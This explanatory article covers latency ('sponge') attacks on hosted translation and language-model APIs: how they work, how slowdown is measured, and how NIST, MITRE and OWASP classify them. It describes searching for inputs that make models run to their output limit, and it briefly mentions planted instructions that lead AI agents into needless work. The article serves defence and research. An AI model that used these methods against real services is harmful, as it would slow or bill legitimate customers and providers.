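# Denial-of-service risks for hosted AI services: attacks that slow translation and language-model APIs, how the slowdown is measured, and what operators can do

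## Hosted AI services and what it means to deny them

A hosted AI service is a machine-learning model that runs on a provider's computers and serves many customers over the internet. Customers reach it through an application programming interface (API), a set of addresses and message formats that lets one program call another. Companies have sold machine translation this way for more than a decade and now sell large language models, which write text in response to a prompt, in much the same way.

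Denial of service means making a service unavailable, or too slow to use, for its legitimate users. The familiar method is to flood the service with traffic. A latency attack instead increases the computation each request needs, so that a modest number of requests can tie up hardware that would otherwise serve many more. Researchers also use the terms energy-latency attack, slowdown attack and sponge attack. Whether such an attack harms anyone besides the attacker depends on how the service handles requests.

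### One sentence on its way through a translation API

Suppose a hotel's website shows guest reviews in each visitor's language, and one review contains the sentence "The breakfast was excellent." To get the sentence in German, the hotel's server sends the translation provider a request containing the sentence, the target language and a secret key for the hotel's account. The provider's front-end servers authenticate the request by checking the key, and compare the account's recent use with its rate limit, the maximum number of requests, characters or tokens a customer may use in a given time. If the request passes, it joins a queue. The accelerators that run the model (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) are expensive, so providers share them among customers and try to keep them busy. When an accelerator has room, the model translates the sentence, and the provider returns the German text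 and adds the use to the hotel's bill.

Translation providers usually charge by the character of input and language-model providers by the token, but their costs depend on how long the hardware runs and how much energy it uses. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), which introduced latency attacks on neural networks, points out that providers can price by the query because they have modelled their hardware's average efficiency. For requests far from the average, the price may not match the cost.

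A request can end up far from the average because of how the model processes text. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually split into several. "Athazagoraphobia", an example from Shumailov and colleagues, becomes four. A standard translation model then processes the tokens in two parts. The encoder turns all the tokens of the source sentence into lists of numbers that represent each token in its context. The decoder produces the translation one token at a time. At each step it uses the encoder's numbers and all the output so far to compute how probable each vocabulary entry is as the next token. The software picks one, appends it to the output and runs the decoder again, until it picks the end-of-sequence token, a special entry that marks the end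 of the output and that the customer never sees. Most large language models have no separate encoder. A single network processes the prompt and then continues it by the same loop, with the same kind of stopping signal.

Nothing in this loop fixes the number of steps in advance. A four-word sentence normally yields a translation of about four words, but that is a regularity the model picked up from its training data and no rule of the program enforces it. The only hard stop is a cap on output length, where the provider has set one. Leaving out the network, the response time for a request is roughly

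W + E + n × d

where W is the wait in the queue, E the time to process the input, n the number of output tokens and d the time per output token. Take some invented figures: no wait, 0.05 seconds for the input and 0.02 seconds per output token. A reply of 8 tokens then takes 0.21 seconds. A reply of 500 tokens takes just over 10 seconds, even if the input was no longer.

### Availability as a security property

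Security engineers traditionally want a system to provide confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can get it, so a stranger who reads the hotel's unpublished reviews has breached it. Integrity means that information and results are correct and haven't been tampered with. Someone who makes the translator render "excellent" as "dreadful" has breached it. Shumailov and colleagues define availability as "timely and reliable access to information". It fails if the German page stays blank for half a minute, even if nobody has read or altered anything.

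Research on attacking neural networks began with confidentiality and integrity. The best-known attacks, adversarial examples, are inputs altered so that a network gets them wrong, such as a 30 mph sign that it classifies as a 60. *How to jam neural networks*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post for a general audience by the team behind sponge examples, presented availability as the property that attackers had not yet targeted. A sponge example is an input of ordinary size, found by a search, that makes a model use an unusually large amount of time or energy.

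Attacks on availability also call for different monitoring. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, that a latency attack may leave the model's answer unchanged, often by design. An operator who monitors only answer quality could therefore miss the attack.

### Floods, costly requests and large bills

A service is overloaded when work arrives faster than its machines can finish it. The amount of work arriving per second is the number of requests per second multiplied by the work in each, and an attacker can increase either. Suppose a provider has 50 identical accelerators, each handling one request at a time. If an ordinary request takes 0.2 seconds, the provider can finish 250 per second, and an attacker who relies on volume has to send roughly that many. If each request takes 10 seconds, five per second are enough to fill all 50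 accelerators. Real services are more complicated (for one thing, they process many requests together on one chip), but the same multiplication applies.

The two methods also face different defences. A flood of traffic exhausts bandwidth, connection tables or servers, and operators defend against it with rate limits, filters and spare capacity. Gu and colleagues stress that a single well-formed request of ordinary size often passes these filters, because they check the number and size of requests, and the heavy computation begins only once the model is running.

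An attacker can also try to drive up the owner's costs. Many businesses build their products on someone else's model and pay by use, so anyone who can make the product call the model can run up the bill. The open-source security community OWASP calls this "denial of wallet" in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025), an entry in its list of language-model risks. The servers need not slow down. If the owner has set a monthly spending cap, though, the product may stop working when it reaches the cap, and users will find that hard to tell from an overload. Running up the bill is a different aim more than a different technique, since floods of requests and individually expensive requests can both do it. To know which defence would have helped, an operator still has to find out which of the two the attacker used.

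### Older attacks on algorithms

Attackers have also used slow-to-process requests against software other than AI. Gu and colleagues describe latency attacks as a specialised form of the algorithmic-complexity attack, in which the attacker picks inputs that send an ordinary program down its slowest path. They name hash collisions and slow regular expressions as the most closely related attacks.

A hash table stores items so that a program can find them quickly. A formula called the hash function assigns each item to one of many buckets, and when the items are spread evenly, each bucket holds only a few. An attacker who knows the formula can choose items that all land in the same bucket. The program must then compare each new item with everything already there, so adding 10,000 items takes about 50 million comparisons instead of roughly 10,000. Regular expressions are patterns that programs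 use to check text, such as whether a form field contains a plausible email address. Many matching programs try one way of fitting the pattern to the text and, if it fails, back up and try another. With a badly written pattern, each added character can double the number of ways to try, so thirty characters can lead to a billion attempts.

These older attacks resemble a slow translation in that the input is small and valid but takes far more computation than a typical one. The differences matter more for defence. Programmers largely know how to fix the older weaknesses. They can mix a secret random value into the hash function, so that outsiders cannot predict the buckets, or switch to a matching program whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Both fixes remove the slow path without changing the results. Language models have no such clean fix, because a long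 output is sometimes the right one, and a provider that forbids long outputs also rules out long documents.

Computation also grows more slowly than in a hash-table attack. In text generation, Gu and colleagues explain, it rises in proportion to the number of output steps, so an attacker gains by increasing that number, whereas in a hash-table attack it grows with the square of the input. This helps operators somewhat, because capping output length limits the number of steps. However, nobody can work out a neural network's worst case from its parameters the way a programmer can work out a hash table's from its code. According to the same survey, most published studies use experiments to find inputs that require heavy computation and do not establish a true maximum.

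### Who bears the cost

People often say that an attack "slowed the service" when they mean one of three quite different things.

In the narrowest sense, denial of service means that the sender's own request took a long time. In the formula above, n went up for that request only. Shumailov and colleagues measured this kind of slowdown in their best-known result, where Microsoft Azure's translator went from taking 1 millisecond to taking 6 seconds to reply to their own requests. A slow reply to an attacker doesn't by itself hurt anyone else. It becomes more serious when the attacker and the sender are different people. Some services feed web pages or documents into the model along with the customer's question, so a third party who controls such a page can make the customer's request slow and expensive.

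An attack may also raise the provider's costs, because longer runs use more energy and accelerator time. The provider bears the extra cost if it charges by the character of input, but the customer does if the price depends on output. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Latency Attacks*, list higher energy costs for operators, inflated service fees and a worse experience for users as separate consequences. They add that some attacks raise costs only slightly at any one time, but the damage builds up over long periods. Such an attack might never cause a noticeable delay.

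Denial of service in the full sense begins when other customers have to wait. Their own sentences are as short as ever, so n stays the same for them, but W, the time in the queue, grows. Sometimes d grows too, because accelerators process several customers' requests together. A large slowdown on one request does not necessarily cause this. According to Gu and colleagues, it depends on properties of the whole system, including how much spare capacity there is, whether a timeout or cap cuts the slow request short, and whether delays pile up in a queue. The same slowdown factor can be harmless on one service and serious on another. Most of the research they survey measures only the extra work at the model, so the harm that matters most to other customers has the least direct evidence.

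### How NIST, MITRE and OWASP classify the risk

The current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) defines an "availability breakdown" as deliberate interference with the ability of "other users or processes" to get timely and reliable access, so a slow reply to the attacker alone would not count. The taxonomy still lists energy-latency attacks as a separate class of availability breakdown (NISTAML.014), and notes that an attacker needs only the ability to send queries. For generative AI, its chart of attacks lists "increased computation" under availability. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues remarked that NIST's draft at the time mentioned availability without giving an example of an attack.

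The US non-profit MITRE lists two relevant techniques in *ATLAS* (2026), its catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. "Denial of AI Service" covers floods of requests and inputs designed to require a lot of useless computation. "Cost Harvesting" covers attempts to harm the victim financially. Since March 2026 it has had sub-techniques for excessive queries, resource-intensive queries and agentic resource consumption, in which planted instructions lead an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) to do needless work. MITRE cites sponge examples under resource-intensive queries, and so under cost harvesting, although its description of cost harvesting also mentions delays and outages for legitimate users. An operator who reads only the denial-of-service entry will therefore miss some of the catalogue's material on latency attacks.

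In 2025, OWASP defined unbounded consumption as a weakness in an application that allows "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one run of the model. The category is much wider than denial of service. It covers floods, requests that need heavy computation and denial of wallet, but also the theft of a model by someone who sends enough queries to copy its behaviour. It rose from tenth in the 2025 list to sixth in the 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The rise is weak evidence that attacks have become more common, because the 2026 list was the first for which OWASP (2026) tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents.

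Neither OWASP's ranking nor MITRE's catalogue shows how often latency attacks happen. MITRE grades the maturity of each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. It rates denial of AI service as demonstrated, cost harvesting as only feasible, and the theft of a model through its API as realized. OWASP's 2025 entry cites one real case, an incident at the software company Sourcegraph that involved a denial-of-service attack and tampering with API limits.

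## How response time is measured

A slowdown factor is one response time divided by another, so an error in either changes the result. The tester has to decide which part of the wait to time, whose clock to use, and how to summarize thousands of timings in a few numbers. A bad choice in any of these can hide a real slowdown or make one appear where none exists.

### The parts of a streamed answer

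Response time, also called end-to-end latency, is the time from sending a request to receiving the complete answer. A translation API usually returns the whole text at once, so this is the only delay its customer sees. Most language-model services can instead stream tokens as the model produces them, so the customer can start reading before the model has finished.

Engineers time a streamed answer in two pieces. Time to first token (TTFT) covers the wait in the queue, the processing of the prompt and the production of the first token. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average gap between successive tokens from then on. An answer of n tokens has n − 1 gaps, so

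response time = TTFT + (n − 1) × TPOT

With a TTFT of 0.4 seconds and a TPOT of 0.02 seconds, an answer of 101 tokens takes 0.4 + 100 × 0.02 = 2.4 seconds. An answer of 1,001 tokens takes 20.4 seconds at the same TTFT and TPOT. An attack that only makes answers longer can therefore leave the attacking request's TTFT and TPOT unchanged, and a study that reports only those two figures will miss it.

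The most important measure depends on how the model is used. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* that someone chatting with a model cares about how soon the first token arrives and whether the rest follow steadily (about six tokens per second keeps up with typical reading), while a programmer waiting for a code completion has little use for a partial one.

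TPOT is an average, so it can hide a stall that shows up in inter-token latency, the length of each individual gap between tokens. For example, two answers of 101 tokens can both have a TPOT of 20 milliseconds. In the first, all 100 gaps last 20 milliseconds. In the second, 99 gaps last 5 milliseconds and one lasts 1.505 seconds, so the reader sees the text freeze mid-sentence.

Some engineers divide the total response time by the number of output tokens. *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks* (Chandrasekar and Kramberger, 2026) recommends this normalised figure because it includes queuing and prompt processing as well as generation, and because it allows comparison between workloads with different answer lengths. Agrawal and colleagues object that a long output makes a fixed delay look small. In their example, two requests each wait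 10 seconds in a queue and then receive a token every 20 milliseconds. The request with 10 output tokens scores 1.02 seconds per token, and the one with 1,000 scores 0.03.

Time per token is unsuitable for measuring latency attacks because it can fall while the total response time rises. In the earlier invented example of the translation loop, a reply of 8 tokens took 0.21 seconds and a reply of 500 tokens took 10.05 seconds. The longer reply took about 48 times as long, but its time per token was lower, at 0.020 seconds compared with 0.026.

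Throughput and goodput describe the service as a whole. Throughput is the amount of work it completes per second, in requests or tokens. Goodput counts only the requests it completes within a stated time target. If a service finishes 100 requests per second and 60 of them meet a two-second target, its throughput is 100 and its goodput is 60. Token throughput is an especially poor measure of health during an attack, because very long answers can keep it high while ordinary customers wait. In *Think Before You Grid-Search*, a guide to tuning language-model servers, Liu (2026) treats goodput as the quantity to maximise, with limits on the slowest TTFTs and TPOTs.

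### Whose clock

A client starts its clock when it sends the request and stops it when the last piece of the answer arrives. The measured time includes network travel in both directions, all the time spent at the provider, and any delay in the client's own program. A server's log starts timing later and stops earlier, and how much it leaves out depends on where the programmers placed the log entries. If timing starts when the model server picks up a request, the log leaves out any time the request spent queuing at the front end, which may be most of the wait during an overload.

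Providers and gateways often report a duration in the headers, the lines of information that accompany a reply. LiteLLM's *Response Headers*, the documentation of a gateway that passes requests on to model providers, defines one duration as the time from a request's arrival at the gateway to the reply's return to the client, and lists the gateway's own processing time separately. The first figure thus includes the model provider's work but not the customer's connection to the gateway. OpenAI's *Debugging requests*, as reproduced in an unofficial mirror of its API reference, describes the `openai-processing-ms` header only as "Time taken processing your API request", so a customer cannot tell whether the figure includes time in a queue. Headers normally travel ahead of the answer, so a duration in the header of a streamed reply cannot cover tokens that the model has yet to produce.

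It helps to record both the response time measured by the client and the time reported by the provider. Shumailov and colleagues did this in their experiment on Azure, and the times they measured were longer than those Azure reported because they included network time. If the client's time rises and the provider's does not, the delay lies in the network, the client, or some part of the service that the provider's figure leaves out.

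The client is a more likely culprit than it sounds. Chandrasekar and Kramberger, who work at Google, tested several benchmarking programs against a simulated model server that returned tokens with almost no delay, so that nearly all the time recorded came from the testing program itself. At a target of 1,000 requests per second, programs that ran as a single process added between 8 milliseconds and 58 seconds. Each answer had 200 tokens, so one processor core had to record some 200,000 tokens per second, or one every 5 microseconds. The tokens queued inside the client, and the program counted that queue as the server's delay. The paper models this with a standard formula for the average wait in a queue:

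wait = λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here λ is the number of tokens arriving per second, E[S²] is the average of the squared time needed to handle each token, and ρ is the fraction of time the processor is busy. As ρ approaches 1, the wait grows without limit. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.99 multiplies the wait by 99.

The two engineers' own program, which spreads the work over many processes, added 0.63 milliseconds in the same test. They have an interest in that comparison, but the check they propose works with any tool. Testers log when each request should have left and when it did, and distrust the run if the 99th-percentile gap exceeds a millisecond. Testers should also compare the request rate they set with the rate they got, since one widely used program sent only 146 requests per second when set to send 1,000.

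### Means, medians and the slowest one per cent

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 requests, and 980 take 0.1 seconds while 20 take 6 seconds. The mean is (980 × 0.1 + 20 × 6) / 1,000 = 0.218 seconds, although no request took that long. The median, or middle value, is 0.1 seconds. To find the 99th percentile (P99), the tester sorts the times from shortest to longest and takes the 990th, which is 6 seconds. The 95th percentile is still 0.1 seconds, so a report with no percentile above the 95th would not show the 6-second requests.

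When 2% of requests are slow, more than 2% of page loads can be affected, because many web pages make more than one request. If the hotel's website sends 50 reviews for translation to fill one page, and each has an independent 2% chance of taking 6 seconds, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, so most visitors would see a page with a gap in it.

A percentile does not measure how slow the requests beyond it were. If only 9 of the 1,000 requests in the example took 6 seconds, the P99 would fall to 0.1 seconds, below the mean of 0.153 seconds. If those nine requests took ten minutes each, the mean would rise to about 5.5 seconds, but the P99 would stay at 0.1 seconds.

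*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) timed ordinary users' requests while other requests attacked the same server. One row of its results gives a mean time to first token (TTFT) of 1.07 seconds and a 99th percentile (P99) of only 0.56 seconds. The paper attributes the higher mean to a few extreme delays beyond the 99th percentile. If 99% of requests waited at most 0.56 seconds, they contributed at most 0.55 seconds to the mean, so the slowest 1% contributed at least 0.52 seconds. Those requests must have waited at least about 52 seconds on average, a delay that the P99 alone doesn't show.

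A single percentile is not enough to describe response time. Agrawal and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution, or at least the median, P90 and P99. When they compared two open-source serving systems on a summarisation task, one had the better P99 but was slower around the 90th percentile. The mean and maximum are also worth reporting in attack studies, because a handful of requests can account for most of the harm.

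### Baselines, caches and other sources of error

The baseline needs as much care as the attack, because halving it doubles the slowdown factor. Shumailov and colleagues' 6,000-fold slowdown is based on a baseline of 1 millisecond, and with a baseline of 2 milliseconds it would have been 3,000-fold. Gu and colleagues ask testers to compare an attack with ordinary requests that match it in task and length, on the same model, hardware and settings and with the same number of other requests in progress. They also warn against choosing baseline requests by the quantity the attack is meant to increase. For example, if an attack is meant to lengthen answers, comparing it with ordinary requests that have unusually short answers exaggerates its effect. Gu and colleagues advise stating the baseline explicitly when it is very small.

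Caching can distort the measured slowdown in either direction. A service may store finished answers and return them when the same request comes again. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that Azure's translator did this, because inputs that had once been slow later came back in almost constant time. Language-model servers also use prefix caching, which stores the work done on the opening of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt starts the same way. If a tester sends one baseline sentence a thousand times, caching may shorten the baseline time and make the attack look worse than it is. Repeating the attack input has the opposite effect. Chandrasekar and Kramberger note that the order of requests alone can greatly change the time to first token, and they ask testers to publish the share of input that came from the cache.

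Warm-up also affects measured response times. The first few requests to a new server are often slow. In addition, a language model keeps its working state for each request in accelerator memory called the KV cache, which is empty at the start of a test. The server begins to preempt requests, interrupting some to make room for others, only once this memory has filled. Liu calls results from the first minutes "honeymoon numbers", and a short test may end before it can measure how the service performs under pressure.

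Response times also vary for reasons unrelated to the attack, because network delays and the load from other customers change from minute to minute. Even on their own machines, Shumailov and colleagues found that time and energy sometimes differed by up to a factor of 10 between two servers with similar configurations. When the aim is to time the requests themselves, alternating baseline and attack requests helps a slow drift in the network affect both sets rather than only one.

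Timing one attack input a hundred times shows how much the measurements vary, but not how well the attack works with other inputs. Gu and colleagues warn against counting such repeats as separate attacks. When testing a whole server under load, they treat each complete run as one observation, even if it contains 10,000 requests. High percentiles also need many requests. With only 100, the P99 is the second-slowest time, and one brief network delay can change it.

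Settings that seem unrelated to speed can also affect the results. Chandrasekar and Kramberger ran the same 1,000 requests at two values of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and got 21% more tokens per second at zero than at 0.7. Naming the dataset is not enough to make a test repeatable, because two benchmarking tools that drew 3,000 requests from the same public dataset sent different amounts of text, about 702,000 tokens in one case and 1,052,000 in the other.

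### Coordinated omission

The most damaging error, and one of the easiest to make, is to wait for each reply before sending the next request, as many testing programs do. When the service stalls, the program stalls too, so it takes the fewest measurements when the service is slowest. Tene (2013) named the problem in *Coordinated Omission*, a post to a programmers' discussion group. Losing measurements at random would do little harm to the statistics, but these losses distort them because they coincide with the delays.

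Suppose a tester plans to send one request per second for 1,000 seconds to a service that normally replies in 0.1 seconds. Partway through, the service freezes for 100 seconds. A program that waits for each reply before sending the next request records one 100-second delay and skips the 99 requests it should have sent during the freeze. A program that keeps to the schedule sends those requests too, and they wait about 99 seconds, 98 seconds and so on down to one. If the service clears the backlog as soon as it recovers, the two programs report the following:

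| | Waits for each reply | Keeps to the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Requests timed | 901 | 1,000 |
| Median | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Mean | 0.21 s | 5.1 s |
| P99 | 0.1 s | 90 s |

The service was frozen for a tenth of the test, and the first program's P99 shows no sign of it.

Tene found the same pattern in a published test of logging software, where ten of five million calls had each frozen a tester for about half a second. He estimated that the true 99.99th percentile was at least 35,000 times the published one. Friedrich, Wingerath and Ritter write in *Coordinated Omission in NoSQL Database Benchmarking* that the problem affects almost all load generators and monitoring tools.

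The remedy, according to Guindon (2024), is to send requests at a constant rate and time each one from when it was scheduled to be sent. Some software instead fills in the missing response times afterwards, assuming they would have fallen steadily as the stall ended. Martin Thompson, a software engineer who replied to Tene's post, pointed out that this still makes the system look better than it is, because the missing requests would have added to the queue, and the service might have recovered more slowly or collapsed under the extra load. Denial-of-service studies examine the queue itself, so they can rely only on requests that the tester actually sent.

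### Open-loop and closed-loop load tests

A load test that sends requests on a schedule, whether or not earlier replies have arrived, is an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, a fixed number of simulated users each send a request, wait for the reply, pause for some "think time" and send another. Upadhyaya and Mishra (2026), in *LLMRunner*, give the resulting request rate as

request rate = N / (response time + think time)

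where N is the number of users and the times are averages. With 100 users, a response time of 1 second and a think time of 9 seconds, the service receives 10 requests per second. If an attack raises the response time to 11 seconds, the rate drops to 5. The test has halved its own load at the moment of greatest stress, and the queue can never hold more than 100 requests.

The pair ran open-loop and closed-loop tests on a small language model. In the open-loop test, with prompts and answers of about 128 tokens, response time climbed steeply once the rate passed 53 requests per second. In the closed-loop tests, which used other prompt and answer lengths, response time rose only gradually as the number of users increased from 32 to 80, and throughput kept growing.

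Liu insists on open-loop tests, because an overloaded system in a closed loop receives less work, which makes its slowest response times look acceptable. Chandrasekar and Kramberger make the same complaint about tests that fix the number of simultaneous requests. Upadhyaya and Mishra disagree, at least for chat, where people read an answer before they write the next message and so send requests more slowly when the service slows down. Their conversations also grow longer with each turn, which changes how much memory each request needs. Brooker (2023) explains that both sides can be right, because a closed test can badly underestimate the delays of a service that is open in real use, and an open test can overestimate the delays of one that is closed.

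An open-loop test is usually the better model for a public API, because new customers keep sending requests even when others are waiting. A closed-loop test suits an internal assistant with 200 employees, each of whom waits for an answer before sending another request. Either way, the results should include the request rate the service actually received. A fall in that rate during an attack suggests that the response times understate the problem.

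### Showing that other users suffer

To find out whether an attack delays other users, the tester needs to send a second stream of ordinary requests at a steady open-loop rate and time them separately from the attack requests. This stream runs unchanged before, during and after the heavy load, and the tester compares its response times across the three phases. At 10 requests per second and 20 minutes per phase, each phase yields 12,000 timings, of which 120 lie beyond the P99. The comparison excludes the attack requests' own times, because including them would make a slow attack request look like a slow service for everyone.

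Either the heavy requests specifically or extra traffic of any kind could cause a rise in response time during the middle phase. To find out which, testers can do a control run that replaces the heavy requests with the same number of ordinary ones of the same input size. If other users' requests slow down just as much, the service was short of capacity and the special inputs made no difference.

The tester also has to count failed requests. Gu and colleagues note that reaching a service's timeout or cap turns delay into cut-off answers and refusals. Leaving these out of the timings would be a mistake similar to coordinated omission, since a service that rejects half its customers can still respond very quickly to the rest. Goodput avoids this problem because it includes only requests that meet their targets. A queue that built up during the attack may take time to drain, so measurement should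 continue until ordinary users' response times return to their earlier level, and the results should include the recovery time.

These measurements require a system that the tester owns or has permission to test. A successful experiment on a public service would harm real customers and provide weak evidence, because an outsider cannot hold other customers' traffic steady or see their response times. On a private copy of the serving software, the tester can control both the attack traffic and the ordinary traffic, and compare the server's logs with times recorded by the client. This setup is less realistic, because a copy on one or two accelerators lacks the spare capacity and safeguards of a large commercial service.

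### Why slowdown factors are rarely comparable

Two papers that both claim a tenfold slowdown may have measured different things. Gu and colleagues found that papers use time, energy, arithmetic operations and numbers of tokens more or less interchangeably, but these measures do not increase in proportion to one another. Ten times as many tokens may not take ten times as long, for example, because memory traffic and accelerator sharing also affect the time.

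The factor also depends on how much of the system the authors timed. If one stage takes a fraction f of the normal response time and an attack slows that stage by a factor A, the whole request slows by

1 + f × (A − 1)

provided the stages run one after another and nothing else changes. A tenfold slowdown of a stage that normally takes a tenth of the time makes the whole request only 1.9 times as long. In one attack on vehicle cameras that Gu and colleagues describe, the software that tracks objects slowed by a factor of about 454, and the camera system as a whole by about 28.

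The same attack can give very different slowdown factors, even in the same laboratory. DeepSloth, an attack on image classifiers that normally stop early on easy pictures, raised response time to about 11 milliseconds on two sets of pictures. This was a 22-fold slowdown on one set but a 1.5-fold slowdown on the other, because the second set was already slow to classify. One of Wang and colleagues' attacks multiplied ordinary users' TTFT by 75.6 with short requests in the background and by 41.0 with longer conversations. In another experiment in Gu and colleagues' survey, an attack that roughly doubled the demand on a server multiplied other users' P99 by 2.3 to 12.8, depending on how the requests were spaced.

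Sometimes the factor of increase mostly reflects the model's output limit. If an attack always drives the model to that limit, and ordinary answers have 20 tokens, a limit of 500 gives 25 times as many tokens and a limit of 2,000 gives 100 times as many, even though the attack is no better.

A usable slowdown claim therefore needs a good deal of context. Gu and colleagues ask for the attacker's access and effort, the baseline, a count of the work done (such as output tokens) alongside the time, the effect on the system as a whole, and any caps or defences that were active. Authors who also publish the normal response time T and the share f let readers apply the result to a service with a different time target D. The attack makes a request miss that target only if

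A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

Suppose a request normally takes 0.5 seconds and the model accounts for 80% of that time. An attack has to slow the model by a factor of more than 4.75 to push the response time past a two-second target, or more than 2.25 to push it past a one-second target.

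## How a short text can make a translation model work much longer

Two texts with the same number of characters can take very different amounts of work to translate. One may break into more tokens, so the model has more input to process. Its translation may also continue long after it should have ended. The extra output usually adds far more work than the extra input, because a short text can break into only a limited number of tokens, while a translation can continue until it reaches the operator's limit.

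### Words that break into many tokens

Misspelled or scrambled words match only the shorter entries in a tokenizer's vocabulary, so they break into more tokens than rare words do. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" goes from four tokens to seven when one letter near the end is mistyped, because the error splits "aphobia", which had been a single token. When punctuation separates all the letters, a 16-character text becomes 16 tokens.

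This growth is limited. If the smallest piece is one character, 16 characters can yield at most 16 tokens, four times as many as the correctly spelled word.

Shumailov and colleagues' experiments with RoBERTa give an idea of the effect of extra input alone. The model reads text and returns a judgement without writing anything, so it has no output to prolong. On two tasks, deciding whether a sentence is grammatical and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the worst inputs they found used about twice the energy of natural text of the same length and took about 1.3 times as long. With shorter inputs, the time did not rise at all. On a third task, working out what a pronoun refers to, the worst inputs used 27 times the energy and took 21 times as long. A model that writes nothing is therefore not always safe, but the increase was usually modest.

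Words that are split into several tokens can also lengthen a translator's output. An unfamiliar word in the target language takes several tokens too, and the decoder runs once for each token.

### Translations that do not end

Because a model learns from its training data when to produce the end-of-sequence token, it can fail to do so on a sentence unlike those in the data. The decoder also reads its own earlier output at every step, so one error in a translation can make further errors more likely.

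If the model never produces the end-of-sequence token, the translation runs to the maximum length. *NMTSloth* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) checked this maximum for 1,455 public translation models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Of the 1,400 whose configuration files stated a maximum, 98% had one between 500 and 600 tokens, and none had a time limit.

Real translations rarely come near such a maximum. In a large collection of United Nations documents, Chen and colleagues found that translations from French into English had a median length of 24 tokens and a maximum of 97, while those from Chinese into English had a median of 41 and a maximum of 179. A French–English translator with a common limit of 512 tokens can therefore produce output about 21 times as long as the median translation. Developers choose a high limit to prevent an endless loop, and it normally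 has no effect. Lowering it to 42 would truncate about half of the translations from Chinese into Russian.

In *LLMEffiChecker*, which extends the same project with data from 2023 and 2024, Feng, Han and colleagues repeated the survey with 20,543 public text-generation models. Among the 14,266 that stated a maximum, it ranged from 8 to 16,896 tokens, and the paper reports that 63% of models set it above 300. If a model's file states no maximum, Hugging Face's software defaults to 20 tokens, which is too short for most purposes, so the operator has to choose a limit. Both surveys counted default settings in shared files, which operators can override. They show how long runaway output could get in a careless deployment, but not what limits commercial providers use.

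### How the work grows

Suppose a text has m input tokens and its translation has n output tokens. Each of the n decoder runs consults the m input tokens and the output so far. Shumailov and colleagues therefore estimate that the work in the decoding loop grows with

m × n

multiplied by the sizes of the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. If a 16-character text goes from 4 tokens in and 4 out to 16 in and 400 out, m × n rises from 16 to 6,400, a 400-fold increase. The extra input contributes a factor of 4 and the extra output a factor of 100.

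For short texts, this formula overstates the effect of the input. Each decoder run also does a lot of work that does not depend on m, so the time follows n more closely than m × n. Consistent with this, when Chen and colleagues made one translator's output 28 times as long, translation took 33 times as long on an ordinary processor and 21 times as long on a GPU.

### Searching for sponge examples

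It is hard to predict from reading a text whether a translation model will fail to finish it, so researchers search by trial and error. Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on natural selection, which needs a score for each text but no theory of why some texts make the model work harder. The program starts with a pool of random texts, runs each through the model and scores it by how much work the model does. It then makes each text in the next pool by joining parts of two texts from the top-scoring tenth and changing some of the words at random.

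An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate the score by estimating how many operations each text requires. An outsider who can only send requests has to measure time or energy instead. Shumailov and colleagues tried both measurements on an English–French translator. The time measurements were noisier because they also depend on the state of the hardware, but a search guided by time alone still found more demanding inputs. Those inputs also used more energy on a simulated chip that was not used in the search.

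The main laboratory results come from searches that had access to the model. The team attacked four translators with short inputs of a fixed length, using a pool of 1,000 texts and 1,000 rounds of selection. They then compared the best inputs with natural sentences and random strings of the same length on a GeForce 1080 Ti, a consumer GPU. The names in brackets refer to WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. Each figure is a multiple of the value for natural text.

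| Translator | Random text, time | Sponge examples, time | Sponge examples, energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French (WMT14) | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| English–German (WMT16) | 1.5 | 24.2 | 27.8 |
| English–German (WMT18) | 1.2 | 26.5 | 30.8 |
| English–Russian (WMT19) | 2.5 | 22.9 | 26.4 |

On the WMT16 translator, energy rose from 8.6 to 239 joules and time from 0.09 to 2.09 seconds. (The paper's table labels these times as milliseconds, but using 239 joules in two milliseconds would take more than 100 kilowatts, and the card's limit is 250 watts.)

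Random text made every translator work longer than natural text did, so an attacker can cause some slowdown without any search. For English–French, random strings caused much of the slowdown that the full search did. For the other three, the search made the translator work roughly ten or more times as long as random strings did, presumably because it found texts that kept the translation going, which random strings seldom do.

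These inputs lost most of their effect on other models. The team sent sponge examples made for the WMT16 English–German translator unchanged to the other three, simulating an attacker who could neither inspect nor time the target. Translation on a GPU took 1.6 to 3.3 times as long, compared with 43 times on the original translator. In a separate experiment, random text had slowed the same three translators by factors of 1.2 to 2.5. Much of the remaining slowdown may therefore have come from the extra input tokens, which affect any model with a similar vocabulary, while the failure to stop was largely specific to one model. To cause the larger slowdowns, an attacker needs access to the target or many chances to time it.

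Image models were barely affected. Software usually crops or scales every picture to the same size before the network processes it, and the network returns one label, so an attacker can't increase m or n. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so Shumailov and colleagues instead searched for pictures that produce fewer zeros inside the network. These pictures raised estimated energy use by only 1–3% on a simulated chip, a difference too small to detect reliably on a real GPU.

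### One changed character

Sponge examples evolved from random text don't have to look like sentences. Chen and colleagues asked whether a normal sentence with one small change could have the same effect. In their opening example, adding one letter to a German word increased the time taken to translate the text into English from 0.876 to 20.382 seconds.

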